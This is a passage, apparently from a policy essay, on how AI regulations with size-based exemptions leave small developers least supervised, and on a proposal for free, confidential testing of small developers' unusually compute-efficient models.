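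The effect depends on how lawmakers write the rule. A wait that applies only to models well beyond the frontier mainly slows the leaders. California's revenue threshold spares small companies its heaviest duties, and the original FRONTIER Act would also have varied its requirements with a developer's size. But these exemptions would leave the kind of small group that Byrnes expects to find the decisive method with the least supervision. Lawmakers could reduce this gap in supervision by asking small developers to submit models that perform unusually well for the compute used to a free, confidential test, and reserving expensive audits for larger companies.
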